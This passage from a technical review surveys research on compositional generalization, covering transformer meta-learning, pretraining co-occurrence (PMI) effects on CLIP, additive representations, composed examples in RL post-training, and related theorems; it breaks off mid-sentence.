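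Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the test episodes were. If the names of words and colors are ignored, 179 of the 200 validation episodes use a set of function rules that also occurs in training. High scores on these episodes could therefore partly reflect memorized sets of rules. This objection does not apply to the grammar used in the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni excluded that grammar from training under any renaming.

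Yet the transformer was unreliable even on that grammar. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave 100 new queries to the version trained only on correct answers, trying each query with every assignment of words to colors. The model was always right on 51 queries and always wrong on 25. On one complex query, accuracy ranged from 16% to 62% depending on which color was assigned to the word that the study examples only showed by itself. A system that had fully separated the rules from the colors would not show this difference.

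The transformer's abilities also closely followed how rules were sampled. In training, every function produced between two and eight colors. The transformer could learn a new word for repeating a color within that range, though less reliably toward the upper end, where training examples were rarer. It could not learn a word for repeating a color nine times, or even for outputting it once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without rules of length four, it became unreliable at that length, even though the training data still included shorter and longer rules. The original training set had favored short rules, and when they sampled all lengths equally instead, the transformer struggled in general.

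Lake and Baroni acknowledge their method's main limit, which is that a new episode must resemble the training episodes, although its queries can combine words in ways that its study examples do not. People do not learn from 100,000 artificial grammars, so the result is weaker as an account of how they become systematic. It is still evidence that data can produce this ability, because the architecture stayed the same while accuracy on "jump" rose from 0.7% to 99.8%.

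### Inferring a new task without being able to perform it

Training on many tasks does not always lead a transformer to reuse their constituents. *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues, 2024) used a teacher hypernetwork with six modules, like the one Schug and colleagues had introduced. Each task combined two modules in random proportions. The transformer saw inputs and outputs, but not the modules, and had to predict the output for a new input. Training covered 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and each module appeared with four of the other five. The test used the remaining three pairs.

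The standard transformer fitted the training tasks fairly well but failed on the new pairs. Yet a linear decoder fitted only to training tasks could recover the module proportions in new tasks from the transformer's internal vectors. The network had apparently inferred which modules the task used but could not use this information to compute the answer.

Kobayashi and colleagues then added a bottleneck that made the transformer compress what it inferred into a short list of numbers. A hypernetwork turned this list into the weights of a small network that computed the answer. This version succeeded on the new pairs, but it is no longer a standard transformer. The researchers also showed that a simplified transformer layer could carry out the hypernetwork's computation with suitable weights. The standard transformer's architecture therefore seems able to represent a solution, but training didn't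 find it.

With six training pairs in each condition, splitting the modules into two disconnected groups greatly reduced the bottleneck version's accuracy on new pairs but hardly affected the standard transformer, which did poorly either way. Connected training support seems to help only a network that has learned to use the modules. On control tasks unrelated to the modules, the standard transformer had modest success, while the bottleneck version failed completely. This suggests the standard transformer relied on a more general way of predicting outputs from nearby examples.

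Low task diversity could be part of the reason. Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons succeeded after training on hundreds of combinations or more, and Kobayashi and colleagues did not test whether using more than six modules would make the bottleneck unnecessary. Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer also had less informative examples than Abedsoltan and colleagues' step-by-step models. Each parity example showed the result of every operation, whereas each hypernetwork example gave a single number that depended on both modules.

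## How often concepts occur together in image and text data

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly chose which constituents occurred together. Nobody controls this in images and text collected from the web, and every dataset covers only a small share of the possible combinations. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that 216 captions in a sample of 10 million image captions mention a cat and a car, and only six of those also mention orange or grey.

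A pair can be rare because its members are rare or because they seldom meet. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) separates these cases by comparing how often two concepts occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of captions that contain $a$ and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both. PMI is zero if the concepts occur independently.

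Suppose that "butter" and "speaker" each appear in 10,000 of a million captions. By chance, they would share about 100 captions. If they share only one, their PMI is

$$\ln\frac{0.000001}{0.01 \times 0.01} = \ln 0.01 \approx -4.6.$$

Two rare words that each appear in 100 captions, and appear together in one, have a PMI of about +4.6. This pair is as frequent as the first, but only the first pair consists of common concepts that rarely occur together.

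### Rare pairs in CLIP

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how PMI relates to CLIP's accuracy. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. It can classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a banana". All the image encoders in this study were vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens.

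The training data were LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web. Qu and Xie removed function words from the captions, reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms and kept the 21,718 that occurred more than 10,000 times. They then counted how often each word and each pair occurred, adding a small correction so that pairs that never shared a caption would have a finite PMI.

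The test used 200,000 pairs with a wide range of PMI values. Each pair combined an object class from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with another word. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, an image generator turned the caption into a picture, and CLIP classified the object in the picture. For example, CLIP recognized a music speaker with a cable around it, but labeled a speaker with butter melting on it as a joystick.

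CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest image encoder and 13.4 for the largest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but a correlation this high must be based on averages over groups of images, because CLIP's answer to a single image is either right or wrong. The 14-point gap therefore gives a better idea of the size of the effect.

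Image generators may also draw unusual pairs badly, which would make the low-PMI images harder for any model. Qu and Xie therefore ran a second test with real ImageNet photographs. They pasted a picture of another object at a random place in each photograph, covering at most 10% of the original size. The gap between high and low PMI was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75.

Fine-tuning CLIP on edited photographs reduced the gap to one point on new edited photographs but made little difference on the fully generated images. The network seems to have learned to handle pasted objects without getting much better at unusual pairs in general.

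### Models built on CLIP

Many models that answer questions about images combine a language model with CLIP's image encoder. Qu and Xie tested two versions of one such model, LLaVA-1.5, one with a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M and the other with OpenAI's original encoder. OpenAI has not released that encoder's training data, so they calculated PMI from LAION-400M for both.

| Type of question | Gap with LAION encoder | Correlation | Gap with OpenAI encoder | Correlation |
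|---|---|---|---|---|
| About text in the image | 15 points | 0.70 | 10 points | 0.76 |
| Open-ended | 15 points | 0.62 | 13 points | 0.73 |
| Yes or no | 4 points | 0.80 | Not reported | Not reported |

The effect therefore carried over to models built on CLIP. The two encoders gave similar results, which suggests that many of the same pairs are rare in different web datasets.

The image encoder may not be the only cause, however. Qu and Xie calculated each question's PMI from the words in both the question and the correct answer. If the answer often appears with the words in the question, the language model is more likely to guess it without using the image. The model showed a related bias on questions whose correct answer was "yes". It gave that answer more often when the concepts in the question had a high PMI.

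### Combinations that never occurred

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested whether CLIP could match captions with real photographs of objects that had never all appeared together in its training data. They counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging model found it in the picture.

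For each test example, the researchers calculated the geometric mean of the objects' training frequencies. If one object appears in 100 training images and another in a million, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. A rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean considerably, which is appropriate if CLIP has to recognize each object separately.

This score predicted how often CLIP ranked the correct match among its top ten. The relationship held for training sets of different sizes, and for both vision transformers and ResNets, which are convolutional networks. CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when finding the photograph that matched a caption, but slightly worse on new ones when finding the caption that matched a photograph.

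Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP can recombine objects it has learned separately, and that its main limitation is with rare objects. They recommend making object frequencies more even. But the test checks only whether the whole set of objects is new. A photograph of a dog, a frisbee and an umbrella counts as a new combination even if the training data included thousands of photographs of dogs with frisbees. Between 89% and 98% of the examples in the photograph-to-caption test counted as new, partly because many photographs contain background objects that captions don't mention consistently.

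### How the two findings fit together

The two studies measure different parts of a pair's frequency. If $g = \sqrt{p(a)\,p(b)}$ is the geometric mean of the two single frequencies, the definition of PMI gives

$$\ln p(a,b) = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + 2\ln g.$$

Wiedemer and colleagues found that accuracy rises with $g$, and Qu and Xie found that it rises with PMI. These findings can both be true, since CLIP may recognize common objects better than rare ones and still do worse when a common object appears alongside objects it rarely appears with.

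The findings are harder to reconcile for pairs that never occur together. Qu and Xie's correction gives all such pairs the same joint count, so pairs of the most common concepts have the lowest PMI. If accuracy always rose with PMI, then among new combinations CLIP should do worst on those of very common objects, but Wiedemer and colleagues' models did best on these. The correlation with PMI therefore probably does not hold among pairs that never share a caption. An analysis that includes both measures could settle this, but neither study reports one.

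The tasks also differ in difficulty. A model may need to recognize only some of the objects in a photograph to rank it among the top ten, while Qu and Xie's main test counted only CLIP's first choice.

Both studies are mainly correlational, because neither changed which combinations CLIP saw in its original training. Pasting an object into a photograph changes only the test image, so it shows that the added object affects CLIP's answer, but not that the training counts are the reason. Butter and speakers, for example, belong to different settings, which may explain both why they rarely share a caption and why they are hard to recognize together.

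### Varying the training images

Uselis and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on images with two labeled attributes, such as the shape and color of a digit. Each attribute had $n$ possible values, and each value appeared in $k$ training combinations. For example, with three digits, three colors and $k = 2$, training covered six of the nine combinations. This let them vary three properties of the data.

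| What increased | What stayed fixed | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | The training combinations | Little improvement |
| Number of values, $n$ | Combinations per value | Improved |
| Combinations per value, $k$ | Number of values | Improved |

In the second row, adding values while keeping $k$ fixed helped even though it reduced the share of combinations that training covers. Extra verbs similarly helped transformers on SCAN.

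The main test of whether more images help is less informative than it looks, because it used $k = 1$, meaning each digit appeared in only one color. A network could identify every digit by its color, and more images of the same combinations could not correct this. But the researchers also found no benefit from more images in a fairer test, which used photographs of real objects and two combinations per value.

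Most of these results come from a ResNet-50. The researchers also trained vision transformers, with these results on new combinations:

| Images | Combinations covered | Training images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 40% | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Colored digits | 80% | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Abstract shapes | 92% | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| Abstract shapes | 92% | 120,000 | Not reported | 57.3% |

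Doubling the coverage of colored digits greatly improved the transformer's accuracy, while the run with twice as many images of abstract shapes did worse than the original run. These results agree with the main finding but come from only a handful of runs. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test combinations to choose which version of each network to keep.

### Additive representations

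As coverage widened, the networks' representations became additive, so that the vector for a red 3, for example, was close to $u_{\text{red}} + v_3$. Uselis and colleagues measured how well such sums reproduced the network's vectors and found three stages:

- When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, the networks often could not separate the attributes, and accuracy on new combinations was near chance.
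- Between about 25% and 75%, a linear classifier trained on all combinations could read both attributes from the network's vectors, but the vectors were only partly additive. Accuracy on new combinations was 60–80%.
- Above 75%, sums explained more than 80% of the variation in the vectors, and accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets.

Like Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer, the networks in the middle stage contained information that they often failed to use correctly on new combinations.

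With an additive representation, the vectors for new combinations can be calculated by adding and subtracting the vectors for familiar ones, as in the additive grid. Uselis and colleagues proved that two training combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to identify both attributes in every combination. With ten digits and ten colors, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

The proof uses a cycle of training combinations that pairs digit 1 with colors 1 and 2, digit 2 with colors 2 and 3, and so on, up to digit $n$ with colors $n$ and 1. This gives $2n$ equations for the $2n$ unknown attribute vectors. Contrary to the proof, these equations are not independent, because one follows from the others. The result still holds, because the only change the equations allow is adding a constant vector to every color vector and subtracting it from every digit vector. Requiring the vectors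 for each attribute to sum to zero rules out that change.

The theorem assumes that the representation is exactly additive, that each training combination has the same number of images, and that the attribute vectors together span $2n-1$ dimensions. Two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier on top of an additive representation, but they may not be enough to produce one. Networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only after seeing more than three quarters of the combinations.

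### Partial structure in DINO and CLIP

Uselis and colleagues also looked for additive structure in pretrained versions of CLIP and of DINO, a family of models trained on images without captions or labels. The largest version of each was a vision transformer. The researchers estimated the attribute vectors from two combinations per attribute value and used these vectors to classify new combinations.

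On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute, but no model came close to perfect accuracy on all attributes. CLIP did best with color, and DINO with attributes such as shape and orientation. More flexible classifiers also needed training on a large share of the possible combinations. On the abstract shapes, accuracy rose from 70% to 95% with the DINO transformer and from 64% to 84% with CLIP as the share of combinations used to train the classifier increased from 25% to 93%.

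Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, later examined whether a model can generalize without this structure. They considered two-valued attributes and linear classifiers trained on the outputs of a fixed image encoder. They required a classifier to be right about every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. They proved that, under these conditions, the representation must be additive and changing one attribute must move the vector at right angles to changes in any other. Requiring identical probabilities is very strict, and real models could generalize well without meeting this condition.

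In the pretrained models they tested, sums explained about 40–60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models with more additive representations were also more accurate on new combinations. This is a correlation, like the one Redhardt and colleagues found between decodable constituents and success in image generators.

### Changing what CLIP sees together

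Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled which classes of object appeared in which visual styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, in CLIP's training data. They then tested CLIP on sketches of classes that had appeared in training only in other styles. The last row of the table gives a comparison model that was also trained on sketches of the tested classes.

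| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Many styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Many styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| Many styles, and sketches only of classes that were not answer options | 36.9% |
| Many styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

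A greater variety of styles helped, but adding sketches of other classes slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers suspected that CLIP had learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it had seen as sketches. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test, so CLIP could wrongly choose them. Replacing those sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy by almost nine points, which is consistent with this explanation.

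Variety in the training data did not help with every style. For simple line drawings from the game Quick, Draw!, CLIP classified 50.7% of the images correctly when its training data included such drawings of the same class, but only 1.7% when it did not. Its image encoder processed these drawings differently from other styles, so what it had learned about a class from those styles helped little. The main experiments used a ResNet-50, but checks with two kinds of vision transformer gave consistent results.

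### Counts in language-model training data

Similar counts exist for language models, but they mostly cover facts stated in the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 relations that link pairs such as a country and its largest city. They counted how often the two members of each pair appeared together in the training data of three transformers (GPT-J and two versions of OLMo). For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens.

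They then tested whether a single linear map could turn the model's internal vector for a country into its vector for the city, and likewise for the other relations. The map's quality correlated at 0.82 with how often the pairs occurred together, but only at 0.66 and 0.59 with the frequencies of the first and second members alone. Nearly perfect maps appeared once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo. How early in training the model reached this number did not matter.

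Correct answers did not always require a linear map. With a few examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, even though the linear map worked poorly and stars had occurred together with their constellations only about 21 times on average. The study did not change the training data, and it tested recall of facts that the text contains, which is a different task from handling new combinations.

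Co-occurrence may also matter less as training continues. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examined how models learn to connect words with descriptions of the surrounding scene. At first, transformers' progress on each word followed how often the word and scene occurred together, but later gains followed these counts less closely.

Tests of how large language models handle new combinations usually have to assume that the combinations are new. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked language models questions such as whether a counterfeit watch is still a watch. The largest models could draw human-like conclusions about unfamiliar adjective-noun pairs when the context determined the answer. Without context, their answers were distributed similarly to people's on at most 75% of the dataset. A follow-up,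 *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025), notes that pairs such as "counterfeit scarf" never occur in a large corpus, but that they are only assumed to be absent from the models' own training data. It also examines whether a model could answer by analogy with similar pairs instead of combining the two meanings.

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about training data by adding invented words to it. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes language models trained on ordinary text mixed with statements about invented entities and properties. These statements accounted for about 2–4% of the tokens and let the researchers control exactly which entities occurred with which properties. When entities in the same category shared properties, the models could use this pattern to predict which other entities had a new property. Without shared properties, the models extended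 new properties to entities in other categories as readily as to those in the same category.

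## Composed examples in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pre-training on general text, most language models go through two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with good responses and train it to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the experiments below, the score depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct.

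A model that already has two separate skills might still need to see them combined during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or practicing each one separately might be enough. Ramesh and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on examples of single functions, and the models did not learn to chain them. A pretrained model could behave differently because it has already seen many other combinations. The models in this section can also write out intermediate steps, which makes composition easier.

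### Two answers from reinforcement learning

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to do arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A composed problem joined several of these, using the answer to one part as a number in the next.

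All the models learned both kinds of problem in fine-tuning, but only some also saw composed problems with two parts. Reinforcement learning on composed problems with three to five parts then greatly improved the models that had seen two-part problems but did not improve the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains but does not teach it from scratch.

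Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had reached a different conclusion with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on 25 string functions with meaningless names such as "func_16", always one function at a time. They then trained copies of this model in different ways. The test combined functions that had not appeared in any composition during training, much like "jump" in SCAN.

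| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model also solved about 15% of problems with four functions. Reinforcement learning thus taught composition to a model fine-tuned without composed examples, but it needed composed problems to do so. Practice on single functions hardly helped. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but models still struggled with problems that needed both.

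The two main results conflict less than they seem to, because the composed problems differed in length. Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues with three to five parts. Both used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each problem. If answer $i$ gets the reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

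If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards equal their mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used groups of eight answers. A model that answers correctly one time in five has an 83% chance of at least one correct answer per group, while one that is correct one time in a thousand has a 0.8% chance.

Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before reinforcement learning, so it probably solved enough two-function problems to learn from. Longer problems may have been too hard for the arithmetic models that had never seen a composed example. Reinforcement learning on two-part problems would test this explanation, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not try it. The two experiments also differed in model size and task.

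*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports the explanation with chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Fine-tuning on composed examples first raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, which also gave the model enough correct answers to learn from during reinforcement learning.

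Composed examples are not always necessary. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes small Qwen models that learned to answer questions from stored knowledge and, separately, from information in the prompt. As fine-tuning on both skills progressed, the models developed some ability to combine them.

### Restoring a missing skill

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, examined what happens when a skill is missing from only one stage. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions, and varied which earlier results each function received. For example, the third function in a chain could receive only the first result, or the first two joined together.

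Fine-tuning used chains of three functions, which together covered every function. The researchers then removed every chain containing any of eight functions from the reinforcement-learning set. Accuracy on new chains with these functions was lower than when the reinforcement-learning set included them, even though they had appeared in fine-tuning.

Putting the eight functions back inside compositions restored much of the lost accuracy. Single-function examples brought only a partial recovery that did not carry over well to longer chains, and they had almost no effect when the researchers added them to fine-tuning instead. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed one way of passing results between functions, except that examples with shorter chains restored more accuracy than those with longer chains.

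In a separate comparison, Kong and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model and ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three. Accuracy on new chains of four rose from 4.8% to 14.8% with single functions and to 42.6% with chains of three. When fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both used only chains of three, reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points.

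### Using different combinations in each stage

Kong and colleagues also varied how many combinations the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sets shared. Accuracy on familiar combinations hardly changed. On new combinations, models did best when the two sets shared none and worst when the fine-tuning set included every combination in the reinforcement-learning set.

The researchers suggest that unfamiliar combinations make the model explore beyond the solutions it has imitated. Wider coverage could be another reason, because the model sees more distinct combinations when two sets of a given size don't overlap. Wider coverage also helped in many of the earlier experiments.

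The two sets should still share their constituents. In another experiment, fine-tuning either covered all the functions or left out four, while reinforcement learning always used all of them. The table shows accuracy after both stages.

| Fine-tuning set | Familiar chains of three | New chains of two | New chains of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 98% | 67% | 55% |
| Four functions missing | 96% | 52% | 36% |

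Reinforcement learning did not make up for the missing functions, and accuracy on familiar chains barely showed the problem. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning on compositions that cover every skill, and then reinforcement learning on new combinations of those skills.

### Joining ordinary mathematics problems

String functions are easy to chain because each takes a string and returns one. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, found a way to link ordinary problems from a set of 12,000 mathematics questions. Suppose the first problem asks for the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7| = 3$. The answer is 7, and the joined problem calls this sum $X$. It then replaces a number in the second problem, such as 1, with $Y$ and states that $Y$ is 6 less than $X$. The model must solve the first problem to find $Y$, but the final answer is still that of the second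 problem, so an automatic checker can mark it.

Xu and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on either the original problems or joined pairs, then tested the models on chains of three problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on original problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
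| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The 30-billion-parameter model uses only part of its network for each token, so its size is not directly comparable with the others. Every model gained at least ten points from training on the joined pairs. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the format, since only the models trained on pairs had seen statements such as "$Y$ is 6 less than $X$" in that training. Average accuracy rose less, by 3.3 to 10.5 points, on ordinary tests of mathematics and general knowledge, which do not use this format.

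Several comparisons with the smallest model help to identify the cause of the improvement on ordinary tests.

| Training problems | Average accuracy on ordinary tests |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems side by side, with no link | 24.8% |
| Linked pairs, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Linked pairs | 30.3% |
| Linked triples | 29.8% |

Longer prompts alone did not help, and linked problems helped only when the model had to work out an intermediate answer and then use it. The model rarely bypassed the first problem, since only 0.43% of the responses that Xu and colleagues analyzed had a correct final answer but a wrong answer to that problem.

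Training on triples alone was no better than training on pairs. Training on single problems, then pairs, then triples raised the average to 36.4%, although the extra stages also meant more training. Starting with short chains had also helped transformers learn to combine several facts.

### Longer chains and new combinations

A composed problem can be new because it is longer than any in training, or because it combines parts in a new way at a familiar length. Xu and colleagues' chains of three test greater length, while Yuan and colleagues' test on pairs and Kong and colleagues' table of new chains test new combinations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested models on problems with as many parts as those used in reinforcement learning, and did not hold out particular combinations. Their result therefore shows when a model can learn to compose, but is weaker evidence about compositional generalization.

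Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested both kinds of novelty separately with the Countdown puzzle. The model must combine a list of numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. For example, if the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. The usual way of generating puzzles produces far more simple sums than other patterns, because it can produce $A+B+C+D$ in 120 ways but $A/(B-C/D)$ in only one, so they sampled the patterns about equally often.

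The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct, which is a generous measure.

| Model size (parameters) | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (new) | 6 numbers (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

To test new combinations at a familiar length, the researchers removed the pattern $A/B+C$ and all its four-number extensions, such as $A/B+C+D$, from training. The smallest model still learned to solve puzzles with these patterns, mastering the three-number pattern before its extensions.

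Some structures were much harder than others of the same length. When the final operation in the smallest model's solution to a four-number puzzle was a division, the solution was correct 88% of the time with two numbers on each side, 77% with three on the left, and 61% with three on the right, as in $A/(B-C/D)$. Park and colleagues suggest that this last pattern is hard because the model writes from left to right, so it has to write the division sign before working out the complicated part. The gap was smaller in the largest model.

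He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that structure also affects how much separate practice helps. Their tasks used data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-operation task might ask for the result of inserting 4 at position 2 (counting from zero) in the list [1, 2, 3], which is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task required a series of such operations. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30.

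| Structure of the composed task | After training on single operations | After training on composed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One operation repeated | Marginal gain | Clear gain |
| Insertions and deletions mixed | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Separate branches that later merge | Little gain, soon near zero | Much better, but a sharp fall with length |

Training on composed tasks also preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. Two other models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same contrast on the mixed tasks. Both kinds of training had the same number of steps, so composed training gave more practice with each operation. But the extra practice cannot explain the failure on branching tasks, because all the models were nearly perfect on the single operations in those tasks.

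Errors add up in a long chain of operations. If a model performs each operation correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 30 in a row only 55% of the time. He et al. also note that a long chain can lead to situations that are rare in single-operation training, such as having to combine the results of two branches.

Composed training still helped when the researchers changed the shape of the trees or how densely connected the graphs were. It brought only modest gains on tasks that also required a new skill, such as working in several dimensions. In a small test of tool use, training on requests that needed one function call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, but training on requests that needed several calls worked for both kinds.

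### What the models may already have learned

Most of the comparisons used models that started from the same pretrained network, so the difference in later training can still explain the difference in results, even though the pre-training data are unknown. But the unknown data make it harder to establish that a combination was new to the model, or that a different model would need the same composed examples.

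Yuan and colleagues gave their functions meaningless names, so the pre-training data is very unlikely to have included the tested combinations. But models trained on code have probably seen many nested function calls, so reinforcement learning may have taught Llama to apply a familiar procedure to new functions, which is a smaller achievement than learning to compose from scratch. The arithmetic model in *Select and Improve* may have had similar experience, but it did not benefit from it without two-part examples.

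Park and colleagues tested their base model before reinforcement learning and found that it could already write all the patterns they later held out, but it very rarely did so for puzzles that required them. Reinforcement learning on other patterns seems to have taught the model when to use the held-out ones.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this uncertainty by using a transformer whose pre-training data were fully known. The transformer first learned chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, and reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, it solved held-out problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions helped only early on, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. These results are stronger evidence that reinforcement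 learning can build new combinations, but the pre-training data already contained chains of rules, so the transformer did not have to learn chaining from isolated skills.

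## What has been proved under assumptions about the data

Theorems about compositional generalization fall into three kinds. A determination theorem shows that any model of a certain kind that fits the training data must also be right about new combinations. A representation theorem shows that some setting of a network's weights gives the right answers. A training theorem describes what gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting weights, will or will not find.

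Schug and colleagues' proof about connected support is a determination theorem, and Redhardt and colleagues' bound on the number of neurons is a representation theorem. Neither shows that gradient descent would lead a transformer to the right solution. Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorem on $D^T$ tasks and the coverage principle do not show this either.

### When the model knows how parts combine

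Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied networks that draw two simple shapes, called sprites, from a description of each one's position, shape, size and color. They write the correct image as

$$f(z) = C(\varphi_1(z_1), \varphi_2(z_2)),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the descriptions, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ draw each sprite on its own canvas, and $C$ lays one canvas over the other. The theorem assumes that the model has the same form and the same $C$, so that it has to learn only $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$.

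The training data must have both compositional support and "sufficient support". If one sprite covers part of another, a single image doesn't show the hidden part, so training needs images of the same rear sprite with the front sprite in other places, such that every pixel of the rear sprite is visible in at least one image. If the functions are also smooth, a model that fits the training images perfectly will draw every other combination correctly.

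The proof is easiest to follow when $C$ is addition. Suppose that the true rule is $z_1^2 + 3z_2$ and that at least one of the two inputs is close to zero in every training example. The rate at which the output changes with $z_1$ depends only on $\varphi_1$, so the data determine the slope of $\varphi_1$ at every value of $z_1$, and likewise for $\varphi_2$. Integrating the slopes gives each function up to a constant, and one known starting point fixes the constants. The output for (1, 1) must therefore be 1 + 3 = 4, although no training example lies near it. If the values of each part form an unbroken range, continuity rules out the kind of shift that was possible between the two blocks of the additive grid.

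A network without this form could add any function that is zero wherever $z_1$ or $z_2$ is close to zero, and it would still fit the training data. Wiedemer and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one of the same size that had $C$ built in. Neither was a transformer. In the training images, one sprite stayed almost fixed while the other varied. The ordinary network reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 on familiar combinations but −0.50 across all combinations, which is worse than always predicting the average image. The network with $C$ built in scored 0.96 and 0.95. When the training images were spread over all combinations, the ordinary network reached 0.93, so it had enough capacity for the task.

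The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When Wiedemer and colleagues let the sprites be partly transparent, no training set could satisfy the sufficient-support condition, yet the network with built-in structure still reached 0.98.

A standard transformer has no separate channel for each part, because attention lets every token affect how the network processes later ones. It also has no known rule for combining the parts. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is unknown for language and that a model would have to learn it.

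### Simplified transformers that must generalize

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, proved guarantees for several kinds of sequence model without assuming that the learner knows the rule. Their simplest transformer computes

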